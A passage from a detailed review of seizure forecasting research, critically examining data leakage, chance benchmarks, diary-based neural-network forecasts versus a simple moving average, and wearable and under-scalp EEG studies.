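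This does not cast doubt on the cycles themselves. Researchers can use the whole recording to check whether last year's seizures fell on the rising part of a cycle, because they are not forecasting anything. The problem arises only when they present the same analysis as a forecast.

*Epileptiform Activity and Seizure Risk Follow Long‐Term Non‐Linear Attractor Dynamics*, a 2025 paper, notes that earlier studies linking multi-day cycles to seizure risk also relied mainly on non-causal filtering, which uses future data. It proposes modeling how slow cycles arise from faster ones, such as the daily cycle. A filter can track a fast cycle with less delay than a slow one, so the model might show a rise in the slow cycle coming before a filter could. The idea is reasonable, but the shorter delay is so far a theoretical advantage.

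In *Learning to generalize seizure forecasts* (2022), models trained on other patients used multi-day cycles to forecast seizures better than chance in 79% to 81% of new patients, compared with 60% for individually trained models. This approach could spare new patients months of recording before their first forecast. But the software would still have to estimate each patient's current phase in the cycle from past data, which is the step that failed in the causal test.

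*SeizureFormer* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2025) avoided filtering altogether by having a neural network learn patterns directly from past days' discharge counts. The mean AUC was 0.79, but only five patients were tested. The network predicted whether the next 1 to 14 days would contain an unusual amount of prolonged abnormal activity, rather than predicting seizures directly. Such activity is a good sign of seizures but is easier to predict than a seizure on a particular day.

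Methods that project a cycle forward from past events, such as those based on seizure diaries, don't need a centered filter. Neither do methods that use a regression to extend heart-rate cycles into the future, as in *Forecasting seizure likelihood from cycles of self-reported events and heart rate*. Yang and colleagues' results therefore have little bearing on these methods, though both kinds have to assume that the cycle will continue at the same pace.

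Future data can also enter a forecast through the seizure times. *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (2020) tracked slow changes in the EEG and compared two ways of identifying high-risk phases. Average sensitivity was 84% using every seizure in the recording and 77% using only past ones. This drop is small compared with the one in the causal filtering test, but it reflects only the loss of future seizure times, not of future EEG.

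Zhang, Sanger and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythms in longitudinal thalamic recordings are linked to seizure risk*, show how easily future data can enter an analysis. They studied seven people with electrodes in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. They deliberately chose a causal filter, but then calculated the phase with a Hilbert transform, which they acknowledge is not causal. They also used the whole recording to choose each patient's cycles.

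Even with this help, forecasts from the phase alone did not beat chance in any of the seven patients. Forecasts that also used the strength of the cycle beat chance in four. Forecasts from cycles in the patients' diaries, with no brain recording, beat chance in five, but they were scored against the same diaries, so any regular habits in how patients reported their seizures would have improved the scores. The preprint, *Rhythms in Longitudinal Thalamic Recordings are Linked to Seizure Risk*, had stated that forecasts from the brain recordings beat chance in all participants.

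Live forecasts would give the most direct answer because they can't use future data. Bern's university hospital, where Baud works, is sponsoring such a trial in San Francisco. According to UCSF's *Epilepsy Cycles Longitudinal Monitoring to Inform Personalized Seizure-risk Estimation*, 14 people with the RNS System will receive daily estimates of their seizure risk, and the researchers will compare these with the seizures the device records. The trial excludes people whose forecasts perform poorly in a training phase, so a good result would apply only to selected patients, as in the NeuroVista trial.

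### Which kind of chance

Even a forecast that uses only past data can look better than it is if researchers compare it with the wrong model of chance. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues raised this problem for seizure prediction in 2009. Andrzejak and colleagues extended the argument to cycles in *Are seizure forecasts and cycles better than chance? What chance?* (2026), which the medical education site Omnicuris summarizes. They generated artificial seizure times from simple random models and found that these times often contained prominent cycles that looked highly significant in standard tests.

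One of those tests is the Rayleigh test. It treats each seizure as an arrow of length 1 pointing at its phase on a dial and computes *R*, the length of the average arrow. If the seizures are spread evenly over the cycle, the arrows cancel and *R* is close to 0. If they all come at the same phase, *R* is 1. For *N* independent seizures, the probability of getting an *R* at least this large by chance is roughly

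$$p \approx e^{-NR^2}$$

With 40 seizures and an *R* of 0.5, *p* is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. But if the 40 seizures came in eight day-long clusters of five, the seizures in each cluster would have almost the same phase on a 20-day cycle, so there would effectively be only eight independent observations. Then *p* would be e^(−2), or 14%, which is not good evidence for a cycle.

Searching for the best cycle length makes this worse, just as trying many electrodes and thresholds did in the early prediction studies. Standard corrections for multiple testing would help, but they don't account for the fact that seizures aren't independent of one another.

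The same applies to forecasts. In one of the simulations, random forecasts of random seizure times had a sensitivity of 79% with warnings on 42% of the time. A Poisson predictor with the same warning time would catch only about 42% of the seizures, but surrogate tests showed that chance could fully explain the higher sensitivity.

Seizure clusters can make such a result more likely by chance. If 24 seizures occur independently, random warnings that cover 42% of the time will catch 20 or more of them about once in 25,000 tries. If the seizures come in six tight clusters of four, the warnings only have to catch five clusters, which happens about 5% of the time.

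Omnicuris reports that Andrzejak and colleagues repeat their earlier advice to rule out several kinds of chance before claiming success. Besides shuffling the seizure times, researchers could keep the real times and scramble the brain recording. The two tests preserve different features of the data, so a forecast that passes both is harder to attribute to chance.

By this standard, the 2021 study did better than many. Its test of the cycle forecasts scrambled the cycles and kept the seizure times unchanged, so clusters of seizures are unlikely to explain the 103 successes. The use of future data is the more serious objection to that result.

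The thalamus study is more vulnerable to mistaking slow drift for a long cycle. Zhang and colleagues identified cycles by comparing the recordings with white noise, in which successive values are unrelated. Brain recordings drift slowly and white noise doesn't, so this comparison can make drift look like a cycle. In one patient, they used a 109-day cycle from a 483-day recording, which covers only four full repetitions.

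Seizures clustered at certain phases of the daily cycle in all seven patients, according to the Rayleigh test. But when Zhang and colleagues compared phase-based forecasts with forecasts trained on shuffled seizure intervals, none of the phase-based forecasts did better. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests measure different things, but a significant cycle was not enough for a useful forecast.

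## Seizure diaries: a retrospective success tested prospectively

Most of the cycle forecasts relied on an implant that counts abnormal discharges. A forecast from a seizure diary needs only a list of dates, which many patients already keep on their phones, so it could reach far more people. Diaries can be badly wrong, as the NeuroVista implants showed, but researchers have thousands of them, some covering years. Daniel Goldenholz, a neurologist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and his colleagues used them to train a forecasting network. It looked successful on stored diaries, but in new patients it did no better than a simple calculation.

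### The first forecast

In *Development and Validation of Forecasting Next Reported Seizure Using e‐Diaries*, Goldenholz, Goldenholz and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on diaries from 3,806 users of Seizure Tracker, a free website and app, and tested it on diaries from another 1,613. For each day, the network used the previous three months of a patient's diary to estimate the probability that the patient would report a seizure in the next 24 hours. No patient was in both groups and the network used only past entries, so the test avoided the data leakage common in scalp EEG studies.

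The network had an AUC of 0.86 over 549,588 test days. The benchmark, which the group called a rate-matched random forecast, had an AUC of 0.83. The network's Brier skill score relative to this benchmark was 0.27.

A random forecast should have an AUC of about 0.5. This one scored 0.83, probably because the score pooled days from different patients, as the overall AUC in the 2016 contest did. Suppose one patient has seizures on 15 of 30 days and another has a seizure on 1 of 30. A forecast that gives the first patient 50% every day and the second 3% every day can't distinguish either patient's seizure days from their other days, so its AUC within each patient is exactly 0.5. On the pooled days, its AUC is 0.80, because most seizure days belong to the patient with the higher forecast. Most of the network's 0.86 could therefore come from identifying which patients have frequent seizures, which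 the patients already know.

An earlier conference abstract describes the benchmark in more detail. Goldenholz, Moss and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Non-EEG Deep Learning Seizure Forecaster to a Rate-Matched Random Forecaster*, computed it as each patient's average daily seizure rate over the previous 84 days. The Brier score was 0.094 for the network and 0.131 for the benchmark. They also scored the two kinds of day separately, and the benchmark got 0.675 on days with a seizure and 0.007 on days without. If *q* is the share of days with a seizure, then

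$$0.675\,q + 0.007\,(1-q) = 0.131 \;\Rightarrow\; q \approx 0.19$$

The same scores imply that the benchmark's forecasts averaged at most 8% on seizure-free days (the square root of 0.007) and at most 32.5% on seizure days (1 − 0.675), or at most about 13% overall. Seizures occurred on 19% of days, so the benchmark's forecasts were much too low. An average of recent seizure days shouldn't fall that far short unless most patients' seizures were becoming more frequent, and the abstract gives no explanation. Some of the network's advantage in Brier score may have come from matching the overall seizure rate. The 2019 cohort was a different selection of 6,803 users, but the 2020 scores were almost the same.

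### Testing the network on new patients

*Prospective validation of a seizure diary forecasting falls short* (Goldenholz, Eccleston, Moss and Westover, 2024) reports the prospective test. The group recruited 46 people with epilepsy, and 25 of them completed enough of the diary to be analyzed, with a median of five months. Goldenholz said in a VJNeurology interview, *Developing an accurate seizure forecasting tool* (2025), that the group kept the same technique and rules. Participants did not see the forecasts, because the group did not want anyone to rely on one when deciding whether to drive.

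The network predicted seizures no better than the patients' own recent seizure rate did, according to *The Secrets Inside Self-Reported Seizure Diaries* in Practical Neurology. Goldenholz blamed the method his group and many others had originally used to measure success, which he called very permissive.

The prospective study changed the diaries as well as the benchmark. Nobody had checked the stored diaries for completeness, but staff contacted the prospective participants every week. A blank fortnight in an unchecked diary can mean that the patient had no seizures or stopped making entries. In either case the next day will probably be blank too, and a network can learn this pattern without learning anything about epilepsy. Weekly checks would remove much of that cue. When the group added the participants' unchecked diaries from before enrolment, the network did significantly better than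 both the random and the moving-average forecasts, which fits this explanation.

With only 25 people, the test can't rule out that the network is slightly better than the simple average. But a network that needs thousands of diaries for training has to be clearly better to be worth using.

### The Napkin method

The moving-average forecast is the number of seizure days in the last 90 days, divided by 90. If *o* is 1 on a day with at least one seizure and 0 on any other day, the forecast for day *t* is

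$$f_t = \frac{1}{90}\sum_{k=1}^{90} o_{t-k}$$

Someone with nine seizure days in the last 90 gets a forecast of 10% for tomorrow. Goldenholz calls this the Napkin method.

The Napkin method is hard to beat because it is close to the best possible forecast for anyone whose seizures follow no pattern. If a patient has a fixed risk *p* each day, independent of other days, a forecaster who knew *p* exactly would have an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). The Napkin method has to estimate *p* from 90 days, which raises the expected score by *p*(1 − *p*)/90, or about 1%. For a patient with a 10% risk, the score rises from 0.090 to 0.091. The method also adapts within weeks if a new drug changes the seizure rate. A better model therefore has to identify which days have a higher seizure risk.

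In *Necessary for seizure forecasting outcome metrics*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored the Napkin method separately for patients with different seizure frequencies, and its AUC stayed between about 0.5 and 0.6. The Boston group considers the method too inaccurate for decisions about safety and uses it as a minimum standard. They think a model must beat it to be clinically useful, though beating it may not be enough.

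### Why shuffled forecasts are easier to beat

Most forecasting studies compare a model with shuffled copies of its own forecasts. The Brier score shows why this is a low bar. Write $\bar f$ for the average forecast and $\bar o$ for the share of days with a seizure. The real forecasts score

$$\text{BS}_{\text{real}} = (\bar f - \bar o)^2 + \text{Var}(f) + \text{Var}(o) - 2\,\text{Cov}(f,o)$$

and the shuffled copies score, on average,

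$$\text{BS}_{\text{shuffled}} = (\bar f - \bar o)^2 + \text{Var}(f) + \text{Var}(o)$$

Only the covariance between forecasts and outcomes differs, and it is positive whenever the forecasts tend to be higher on seizure days. A constant forecast equal to the patient's true rate has a score of Var(*o*). To beat that, the model's covariance has to be large enough to make up for the variance of its forecasts and any error in their average level.

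Take a patient with seizures on 3 of 30 days. A constant forecast of 10% scores

$$\frac{3 \times 0.9^2 + 27 \times 0.1^2}{30} = 0.09$$

Now suppose a model forecasts a 60% chance of a seizure on five days and 0% on the other 25, and one of the three seizures comes on a 60% day.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Constant 10% | 0.09 |
| The model | 0.12 |
| Shuffled copies of the model | 0.14 |

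The model performs better than its shuffled copies but worse than the constant forecast. If it performed this way for a year, 12 seizure days would fall on high-risk days, compared with 6 expected by chance, and the result would be significant in a shuffle test. But two thirds of the patient's seizures would have occurred on days when the forecast was zero.

Chang and colleagues compared the Napkin method with shuffled forecasts in 3,994 Seizure Tracker diaries, in records from 2,350 users of a seizure-detecting wristband, and in simulated diaries. The Napkin method did as well or better in every comparison. It was very unlikely to do worse on the Brier score, because they shuffled a perfect forecast, with 100% on every seizure day and 0% on every other day. The shuffled forecast scores 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.18 for the patient above, which is twice the score of a constant forecast.

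### How scores depend on seizure frequency

A low Brier score means little on its own, because a constant forecast gets a lower one whenever seizures are rarer:

| Seizure days in 30 | Brier score of a constant forecast | AUPRC expected by chance | AUC expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes what share of flagged days have a seizure as the threshold for flagging changes. When seizures are rarer, both the AUPRC and the Brier score fall, which is worse for the AUPRC but better for the Brier score, even if the model has no predictive skill. A team can lower its average Brier score just by recruiting people with fewer seizures.

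Chang and colleagues therefore want researchers to report every score by seizure frequency. They add that a daily forecast is pointless at some frequencies, because someone with a seizure every other day is always at high risk and someone with one a year is almost always at low risk.

### Five models against the same benchmark

The 2024 failure involved one network, so the Boston group tried other models. *Rigorous evaluation of five models for e-diary-only seizure forecasting* (Chang, Moss and colleagues, 2026) used 5,501 stored Seizure Tracker diaries, 1,101 of them for testing. It also tested the models on 36 people from two prospective studies, one lasting five months and the other ten. The abstract divides the 36 into groups of 21 and 15, but the results section divides them into 24 and 12.

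Three of the models were neural networks of different complexity: a perceptron, a network with eight hidden layers, and a convolutional network. Another was a point-process model like the one Proix and colleagues had used on implant data. The last was a cycle model from Melbourne that Philippa Karoly had developed, and her laboratory supplied the code.

The cycle model in *Forecasting Cycles of Seizure Likelihood* (Karoly, Cook and colleagues, 2020) searches the patient's past seizure times for the strongest fast cycle, between 6 and 48 hours, and the strongest slow cycle, from three days up to two months. It keeps a cycle only if it passes the Rayleigh test, and divides it into 20 phases. The risk for each hour depends on how many earlier seizures occurred in the current phase of each cycle. The model needs ten seizures to start and updates after each new one.

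In Karoly and colleagues' test on 50 app users, high-risk warnings covered 14.8% of the time and 69.1% of the reported seizures. They compared this with chance, not with a moving average. The users had reported an average of 109 seizures each, and the test removed repeat seizures only if they came within the same hour, so clusters of seizures may have improved the result. They also checked the method on NeuroVista participants, using their diaries to forecast the seizures that the implant recorded. The method beat chance in four of the eight participants who had enough diary entries.

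On the 1,101 stored test diaries, no model consistently beat the Napkin method. The AUCs were slightly above 0.5. The eight-layer network and the point-process model had a better AUPRC in patients with few seizures, but not a better AUC or Brier score. The cycle model was significantly worse on all three measures.

Its Brier score was worst in patients with frequent seizures. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model gives high probabilities to too many seizure-free days near the peak of a cycle. The scale of its output may also be wrong. As Karoly and colleagues describe it, the calculation seems to use the share of past seizures that fell in each phase. With 20 phases, that share averages 5% no matter how often the patient has seizures. This would be close to the actual daily rate for someone with one or two seizure days a month, but far too low for someone with nine. Rescaling could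 correct such an error but wouldn't improve the AUC.

In the 36 prospective patients, no model differed significantly from the Napkin method. Among those with about two seizure days a month, every model except the cycle model had an AUC below 0.5. Chang and colleagues conclude that seizure patterns differ between groups of diary users, but the small amount of data could also explain the low AUCs. In a five-month study, 90 days of history leave only about 60 days to forecast. Such a patient would have about four seizure days in that time, so the margin of error for one person's AUC is about ±0.3. The prospective group is too small to show that the models are equivalent to the Napkin method, and the evidence against the models comes mainly from the stored diaries.

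More information about the seizures did not help. Chang and colleagues retrained four of the models to forecast only the most severe kind, generalized tonic-clonic seizures, with and without severity ratings as input. None beat the Napkin method on all measures. Goldenholz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Does missing medication acutely change seizure risk?*, followed 27 people for ten months and found that a missed dose did not predict a seizure the next day any better than the Napkin method did. They checked with simulated seizures that their method could detect an effect, but they seem to have placed those seizures only on days after a missed dose. An effect is much easier to find that way than among a patient's usual seizures. They still recommend taking every dose, because frequently missing doses raises the risk.

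Chang and colleagues also ran the shuffle test on every forecast, including the Napkin method. On the stored diaries, the Napkin method beat shuffled forecasts on AUC in 44% of patients, against 5% expected by chance. A team that used only this test could have reported the method as a successful forecasting algorithm. In the prospective group, it passed in 4 of 36 patients (11%), which chance could explain.

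The corresponding figures for the Brier score, 86% and 100%, are harder to believe. Forecasts can beat shuffled copies of themselves on the Brier score only if they tend to be higher on seizure days, and they usually aren't higher on those days in patients with an AUC below 0.5. Perhaps this test again compared the forecasts with a shuffled perfect forecast, which almost any forecast can beat.

For safety, the researchers calculated all the forecasts after the two prospective studies had ended. The patients never acted on a forecast, so the results can't show whether a warning would prevent injuries or cause them. Calculating forecasts afterwards also means researchers could adjust a model until it works. That would be a serious concern if the models had succeeded, but they failed, and extra tuning is unlikely to be the reason.

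### The dispute over the cycle model

Rachel Stirling and colleagues, from the Melbourne side, responded in 2026 with results from their own patients. Chang, Moss and colleagues, in *Deployable seizure forecasting requires clinically meaningful performance*, quote these AUCs in their reply:

| Patients | Forecast | Cycle model | Napkin method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 with EEG | Hourly | 0.70 | 0.47 |
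| 24 with EEG | Daily | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 808 with diaries | Hourly | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 808 with diaries | Daily | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The hourly comparison is unfair to the Napkin method, which gives the same risk at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. Many people's seizures cluster at certain hours, so a forecast that uses the time of day has an advantage. In *Forecasting seizure likelihood from cycles of self-reported events and heart rate*, a model based only on the time of day had an hourly AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.71 for cycles. That study had different patients, but its result suggests that time of day could account for most of the hourly advantage. Karoly and colleagues found that people reported fewer seizures at night, so an hourly diary forecast may also partly predict when the user is awake to make an entry. A better benchmark would spread the Napkin forecast over the day according to the hours of the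 patient's past seizures.

Time of day can't help with a daily forecast, so the daily AUC of 0.58 is the better evidence for multi-day cycles. Chang and colleagues reply that their analysis used the Melbourne code, so the difference must lie mainly in the patients. They recommend excluding people with seizures on more than half of days, which would remove 101 of the 808 diary users and 8 of the 24 people with EEG.

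Those exclusions can't explain the whole result in the diary group. If the reported figures are averages over patients and the other 707 users were at 0.50, the 101 would need an average AUC of 1.14 to bring the total to 0.58, which is above the maximum of 1. The exclusions could explain the whole result in the EEG group, because adding eight people with an average of 0.80 would raise the group's average from 0.47 to 0.58.

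Chang and colleagues argue more convincingly that the improvement is too small to matter. Suppose a patient has seizures on 10% of days, the forecast has an AUC of 0.58, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width on seizure days and other days. If the forecast flags about a fifth of all days, it catches 29% of the seizure days. The seizure risk is 14% on flagged days and 9% on the rest. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the Brier score would fall only from 0.0900 to 0.0896, which fits Chang and colleagues' remark that the two methods are nearly indistinguishable on calibration.

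They also worry that forecasts could cause harm. Surveys by both groups suggest that patients want forecasts, even inaccurate ones, and that some would use them to plan travel. Someone who mistakes a statistically significant forecast for an accurate one might drive on a day with a 9% risk of a seizure.

But their standard could reject a model that helps a minority. They require a model to beat the Napkin method on every measure at every seizure frequency, and report the median patient at each frequency. Practical Neurology cites a study of 1,118 diary users in which 21% had a weekly cycle and 22% had one longer than three weeks. If a model worked well for a fifth of patients and did nothing for the others, the median would barely change. The Boston results therefore make it unlikely that the typical diary user would get a useful daily forecast, but they don't rule one out for people with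 strong cycles. Stirling and colleagues' results suggest that such cycles carry some information, but an average of 0.58 doesn't show which patients would benefit. Researchers could settle this by selecting the patients with the best forecasts in the first half of their diaries, then comparing the same model with the Napkin method on the second half of those patients' diaries.

Day-ahead forecasts from past data alone also failed in *Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles*, even with an implant.

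Researchers on both sides have commercial ties. Robert Moss, a coauthor of the Boston papers, co-owns Seizure Tracker, and three of Karoly's coauthors in 2020 worked for Seer Medical, which makes the app they studied. Moss's stake probably doesn't explain the negative result, since a working forecast would make Seizure Tracker more attractive.

In their joint review, *Seizure Forecasting: The Long and Winding Road to Clinical Translation* (2026), Karoly, Stirling and Goldenholz call the clinical value of forecasting "contentious" and argue that how accurate a forecast must be depends on its use. A hospital that schedules diagnostic monitoring for a day with a 14% chance of a seizure instead of a 10% chance is slightly more likely to record one, and loses little if none occurs. But swimming alone is unsafe for a patient whether the chance is 14% or 9%.

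## Wristbands and electrodes under the scalp over many months

Diaries miss many seizures, and the implants that record them best require an operation through the skull. Wristbands and under-scalp electrodes are a compromise between the two, and both can record for months while people live at home. A full set of scalp electrodes lasts several days at most, according to Hubbard, Beniczky and Ryvlin (2021) in *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy*.

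Depending on the model, a wristband measures heart rate, movement, skin temperature and how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating. It doesn't record brain activity, but the brain controls heart rate and sweating through the autonomic nervous system, so activity that spreads to the areas that control them before a seizure might change both. The same signals show whether the wearer is asleep, so a wristband forecast can beat chance just because the wearer's seizures tend to come during sleep.

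Under-scalp electrodes record brain activity, but usually through only two channels. To implant one device, made by the Danish company UNEEG, a surgeon makes a 25-millimeter cut behind the ear under local anesthetic. Minder, an Australian device, covers both sides of the head but requires a general anesthetic and a small hole in the skull to hold part of the implant.

### Two studies that tested forward in time

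In *Deep learning from wristband sensor data* (2019), Meisel, El Atrache and colleagues put wristbands on patients during several days of hospital monitoring. A neural network classified each 30-second segment as preictal or interictal. When the researchers held out one seizure at a time, the network beat chance in 30 of 50 patients. When they trained it only on earlier data, it beat chance in 9 of 21, and the average AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.63. Part of the drop may come from the change of patients, because the second test required three seizures per patient instead of two. The first test also split the interictal segments at random, which leaked information between the training and test sets, as in the scalp EEG studies.

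Even 9 of 21 patients is probably too high. The time-ordered test used one seizure per patient. Meisel and colleagues trained the network ten times and checked whether the ten AUCs were reliably above 0.5, which shows only that the network performs similarly each time. A useless network would score above 0.5 on a single seizure about half the time. If its ten runs agreed, the result would count as significant, so about ten of the 21 patients could pass by chance.

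*ECG-based epileptic seizure prediction* (2024) found a larger drop with heart rate alone. The study included 39 adults with 252 seizures and used 97 measures of heart rate variability from the hour before each seizure. The classifier's AUC was 0.82 on its own training data and 0.57 when tested in time order. In the time-ordered test, it beat chance for 86 seizures, or 49%. These figures imply 174 test seizures, the number left if each patient's first two were used only for training.

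The 49% is also inflated, because the significance test treats overlapping windows as separate evidence. The software computed the measures in three-minute windows that started every 10 seconds, so an hour contains 343 windows but only 20 that don't overlap. The average AUC of 0.57 is more convincing. If the reported spread of 0.17 is between patients, that average is about 2.5 standard errors above chance, so heart rate probably gives a weak warning. The study used only the hour before each seizure, so it can't show how often the same pattern appears on days without one.

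According to the paper, prediction was difficult because heart rate patterns drifted over time and the changes before a seizure varied in length and form, even among seizures that began in the same part of the brain. A classifier trained on two seizures has little chance of recognizing a third that looks different. The researchers concluded that the method isn't ready for clinical use and suggested forecasting probabilities instead.

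### Watches at home

*Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device using long-short term memory* (2021) tested wristband forecasts outside the hospital. Its six participants also had implants that recorded their EEG, so the seizure times didn't depend on the participants' memory. Forecasts beat chance in five of the six, with an average AUC of 0.80.

Another 2021 study, *Forecasting Seizure Likelihood With Wearable Technology*, based its forecasts on heart rate, sleep and step counts from a smartwatch and took seizure times from diaries. At first the forecasts beat chance in all 11 participants, with an average AUC of 0.74. The researchers then tested the method on data they had set aside. *Epileptic seizure forecasting with wearable‐based nocturnal sleep features* reports that in this test, hourly forecasts beat chance in seven of eight people (AUC 0.68) and daily forecasts in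 four of eight (AUC 0.59). The daily figure is about what the Melbourne cycle model achieved from diaries alone.

In the smartwatch pilot, *Forecasting seizure likelihood from cycles of self-reported events and heart rate*, thirteen people wore a watch for an average of 562 days and reported an average of 125 seizures each in an app. The software began forecasting after a person's first ten seizures, using cycles in seizure times, heart rate, or both. The researchers finished developing the method in August 2021 and then tested it on about eight months of new data from six participants, who didn't see their forecasts.

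Hourly forecasts beat chance in four of the six and daily forecasts in five. The published AUC of 0.77 covers only the four with successful hourly forecasts, but the average for all six was 0.76, so leaving out the other two made little difference.

A bigger problem is that the researchers chose each person's best forecast after seeing the results, reporting whichever of the three types had the highest AUC. The best type changed between the development period and the new data in two of the six people. If they had used the diary forecast for everyone, the average AUC would have been 0.73. Heart rate alone gave 0.64, and a model that used only the time of day gave 0.69. On average, then, the watch added little to the diary. It may still help some people, since one participant's heart rate forecast scored 0.82 during development, compared with 0.69 for the diary.

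The daily forecasts did about as well, with an average AUC of 0.74 for the same six people. One person's forecasts had an AUC of 0.98, but this was based on only six reported seizures. The forecasts were compared with shuffled seizure times, which is an easier test than the Napkin method.

In *Forecasting epileptic seizures with wearable devices*, Nasseri, Stirling and colleagues combined cycles that can be projected up to 44 days ahead with a neural network that detects changes over the last minutes or hours. They tested this hybrid on 11 people with an average of 337 days of heart rate and step counts and seizures confirmed by EEG. It reduced the time classified as high risk by 29% and raised sensitivity by 11%. If both changes are relative, a forecast that caught 60% of seizures while classifying 30% of the time as high risk would now catch 67% while classifying 21% as high risk.

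That would be a useful gain, but an earlier conference abstract, *Optimized seizure forecasting with wearable devices using multi day cycles*, was less encouraging. Across its ten participants, the average AUC was 0.63 for the network and 0.68 for the cycles, and combining them improved the forecasts for only three people. The EEG came from implants, some of them inside the skull. Someone with only a watch would have to train the same model on a seizure diary, and nobody knows how much worse it would then perform.

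### Forecasts from under the scalp

The best-known under-scalp forecasting result comes from one person. In *Seizure Forecasting Using a Novel Sub-Scalp Ultra-Long Term EEG Monitoring System*, Stirling, Maturana and colleagues (2021) gave five people the Minder implant and tested forecasting on the participant with the most reviewed data, who had 134 seizures in six months. They trained the software on the first 14 days and used it to forecast the rest, updating it after each seizure. High-risk periods covered 26% of the time and included 83% of the 119 later seizures, and the AUC was 0.88.

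Stirling and colleagues compare this with the average sensitivity of 66% in the NeuroVista trial. But NeuroVista gave its warnings live, while the Minder forecasts used cycles extracted from the entire recording, including the months being forecast. In the test on patients with the RNS System, no day-ahead forecasts worked once this kind of future data was removed. The woman's seizures were also highly clustered, which Stirling and colleagues acknowledge may have helped. Seizures that occurred during a high-risk period typically came 28 hours after it began.

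The signal was stable from the start, whereas recordings from inside the skull can take months to stabilize after surgery. This finding doesn't depend on how well the forecast worked.

A more careful test used the UNEEG device in six people. Brinkmann, Nurse and colleagues report in *Seizure Forecasting and Detection with Wearable Devices and Subcutaneous EEG* that forecasts from a neural network beat chance in five of them. The full analysis tested the networks in time order on 12 to 36 seizures per person. It tried three network designs, which beat chance in three to five people, so the usual figure of five is the best of three results. All the interictal examples were recorded more than a day from any seizure, which makes the task easier than it would be for a device that is always on. The forecasts also closely followed each person's daily seizure pattern, so time of day alone might explain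 much of their success.

In *Seizure forecasting using minimally invasive, ultra-long-term subcutaneous EEG*, Pal Attia, Viana and colleagues built a general model from six people's recordings. If such models work, new users could get forecasts without first having to record enough seizures of their own.

### What counts as a seizure at home

Under-scalp EEG may be more valuable for recording seizures than for forecasting them. Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues (2025), in *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, followed ten people for up to 15 months and collected almost 72,000 hours of EEG with 754 seizures. The participants left 52% of these seizures out of their diaries, including three of the ten convulsive ones. But 140 of the 506 diary entries made while the device was recording had no matching seizure on the EEG. Most of these entries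 were for seizures without loss of awareness, which a two-channel device on one side of the head can easily miss.

Diary errors can create a false pattern. One participant's diary showed a strong daily cycle, with most seizures in the daytime. The EEG showed no significant cycle, because the person had many seizures at night and didn't report them. A forecast trained on that diary would have rated nights as low-risk, and it would have looked accurate when tested against the same diary.

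Watches can't yet be relied on to detect every kind of seizure. HealthDay reports that a smartwatch app detected nearly all tonic-clonic (convulsive) seizures in a hospital study of 242 people, but a working group of epilepsy specialists cited by Hubbard and colleagues advises against using wearables to detect other kinds. In Viana and colleagues' recordings, only ten of the 754 seizures were convulsive.

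Under-scalp recordings also take a lot of work to label. Software picked out possible seizures for experts to check, with a median of 3.4 false detections a day, or about 1,500 per person over the study. For some participants, it performed so poorly that the experts had to review the entire recording.

Patients might be able to do some of this checking themselves. *AI App Helps Patients Retrain Epilepsy Seizure Detectors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a conversational app that uses patients' feedback in real time to retrain a seizure detector without a clinician. Patients can probably label events well when they know what they were doing, for example if chewing set off the detector, but they can't label seizures they don't notice. If someone dismisses such a seizure as a false alarm, the detector learns to ignore similar seizures. Staff can catch these mistakes on a hospital ward, where they have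 video and full EEG, but not in someone's home.

### Who takes part and who stays

The participants had seizures more often than is typical for people with epilepsy. The Minder trial required at least two seizures a month, and Viana and colleagues required more than 20 a year. Frequent seizures make a study faster but make the method look more practical than it is. The smartwatch software needed data from ten seizures before its first forecast, and collecting them took an average of 96 days. Someone with a seizure every two months would wait 20 months for a first forecast.

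Many participants also dropped out. The smartwatch pilot lost seven of its 13 people before the prospective test. Four stopped recording and could not be contacted, one moved abroad, and two had become seizure-free. The researchers argue that this is unlikely to have biased the results, since nobody had seen their forecasts. But any high-risk days forecast for the two seizure-free people would have been wrong, and an AUC can't be calculated without seizures. In the project Brinkmann and colleagues describe, nine of 39 patients left early. Even among 25 paid healthy volunteers with the UNEEG implant, five didn't complete a year of nightly recording, according to *Minimally invasive surgery for placement of a subcutaneous EEG implant*.

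Those who stayed didn't record all the time. Viana and colleagues' participants wore the external recorder for a median of 18.8 hours a day, but individual averages ranged from 4 to almost 24. Some took it off at the same hours every day, so the EEG missed any seizures at those times. In the smartwatch pilot, up to 55% of a person's heart rate data was missing, and the software filled the gaps with that person's average.

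With so few people left, the success rates are very imprecise. Four successes out of six are compatible with a true rate from 22% to 96%.

Most of this work involved people with ties to companies that sell the technology. Ten of the Minder paper's 20 authors worked for or had a financial interest in Epi-Minder, which makes the device, or Seer Medical, which stores and analyzes its data. Seer also makes the app used in the smartwatch pilot and employed some of its authors. UNEEG employed one of Viana's coauthors and a technician who helped mark the seizures. These ties don't show that the results are wrong, and device studies are hard to run without the manufacturer. But the smartwatch paper's summary calls forecasting "now ready for clinical translation", while its discussion of limitations calls the same results a "preliminary proof-of-principle". The second description is the right one,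 because the prospective test included only six people.

### Prospective tests and current trials

| Forecast | People tested | Source of seizure times | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband in hospital, 2019 | 21 | Video and EEG | Time-ordered |
| Heart rate, 2024 | 39 | Recorded seizures | Time-ordered |
| Wristband at home, 2021 | 6 | Implanted EEG | Stored data |
| Smartwatch, 2021 | 8 | Diary | Time-ordered |
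| Smartwatch pilot, 2023 | 6 | Diary | Prospective, with the best forecast chosen afterwards |
| Hybrid model | 11 | EEG | Time-ordered |
| Minder implant, 2021 | 1 | Under-scalp EEG | Retrospective, with future data |
| UNEEG implant | 6 | Under-scalp EEG | Time-ordered |

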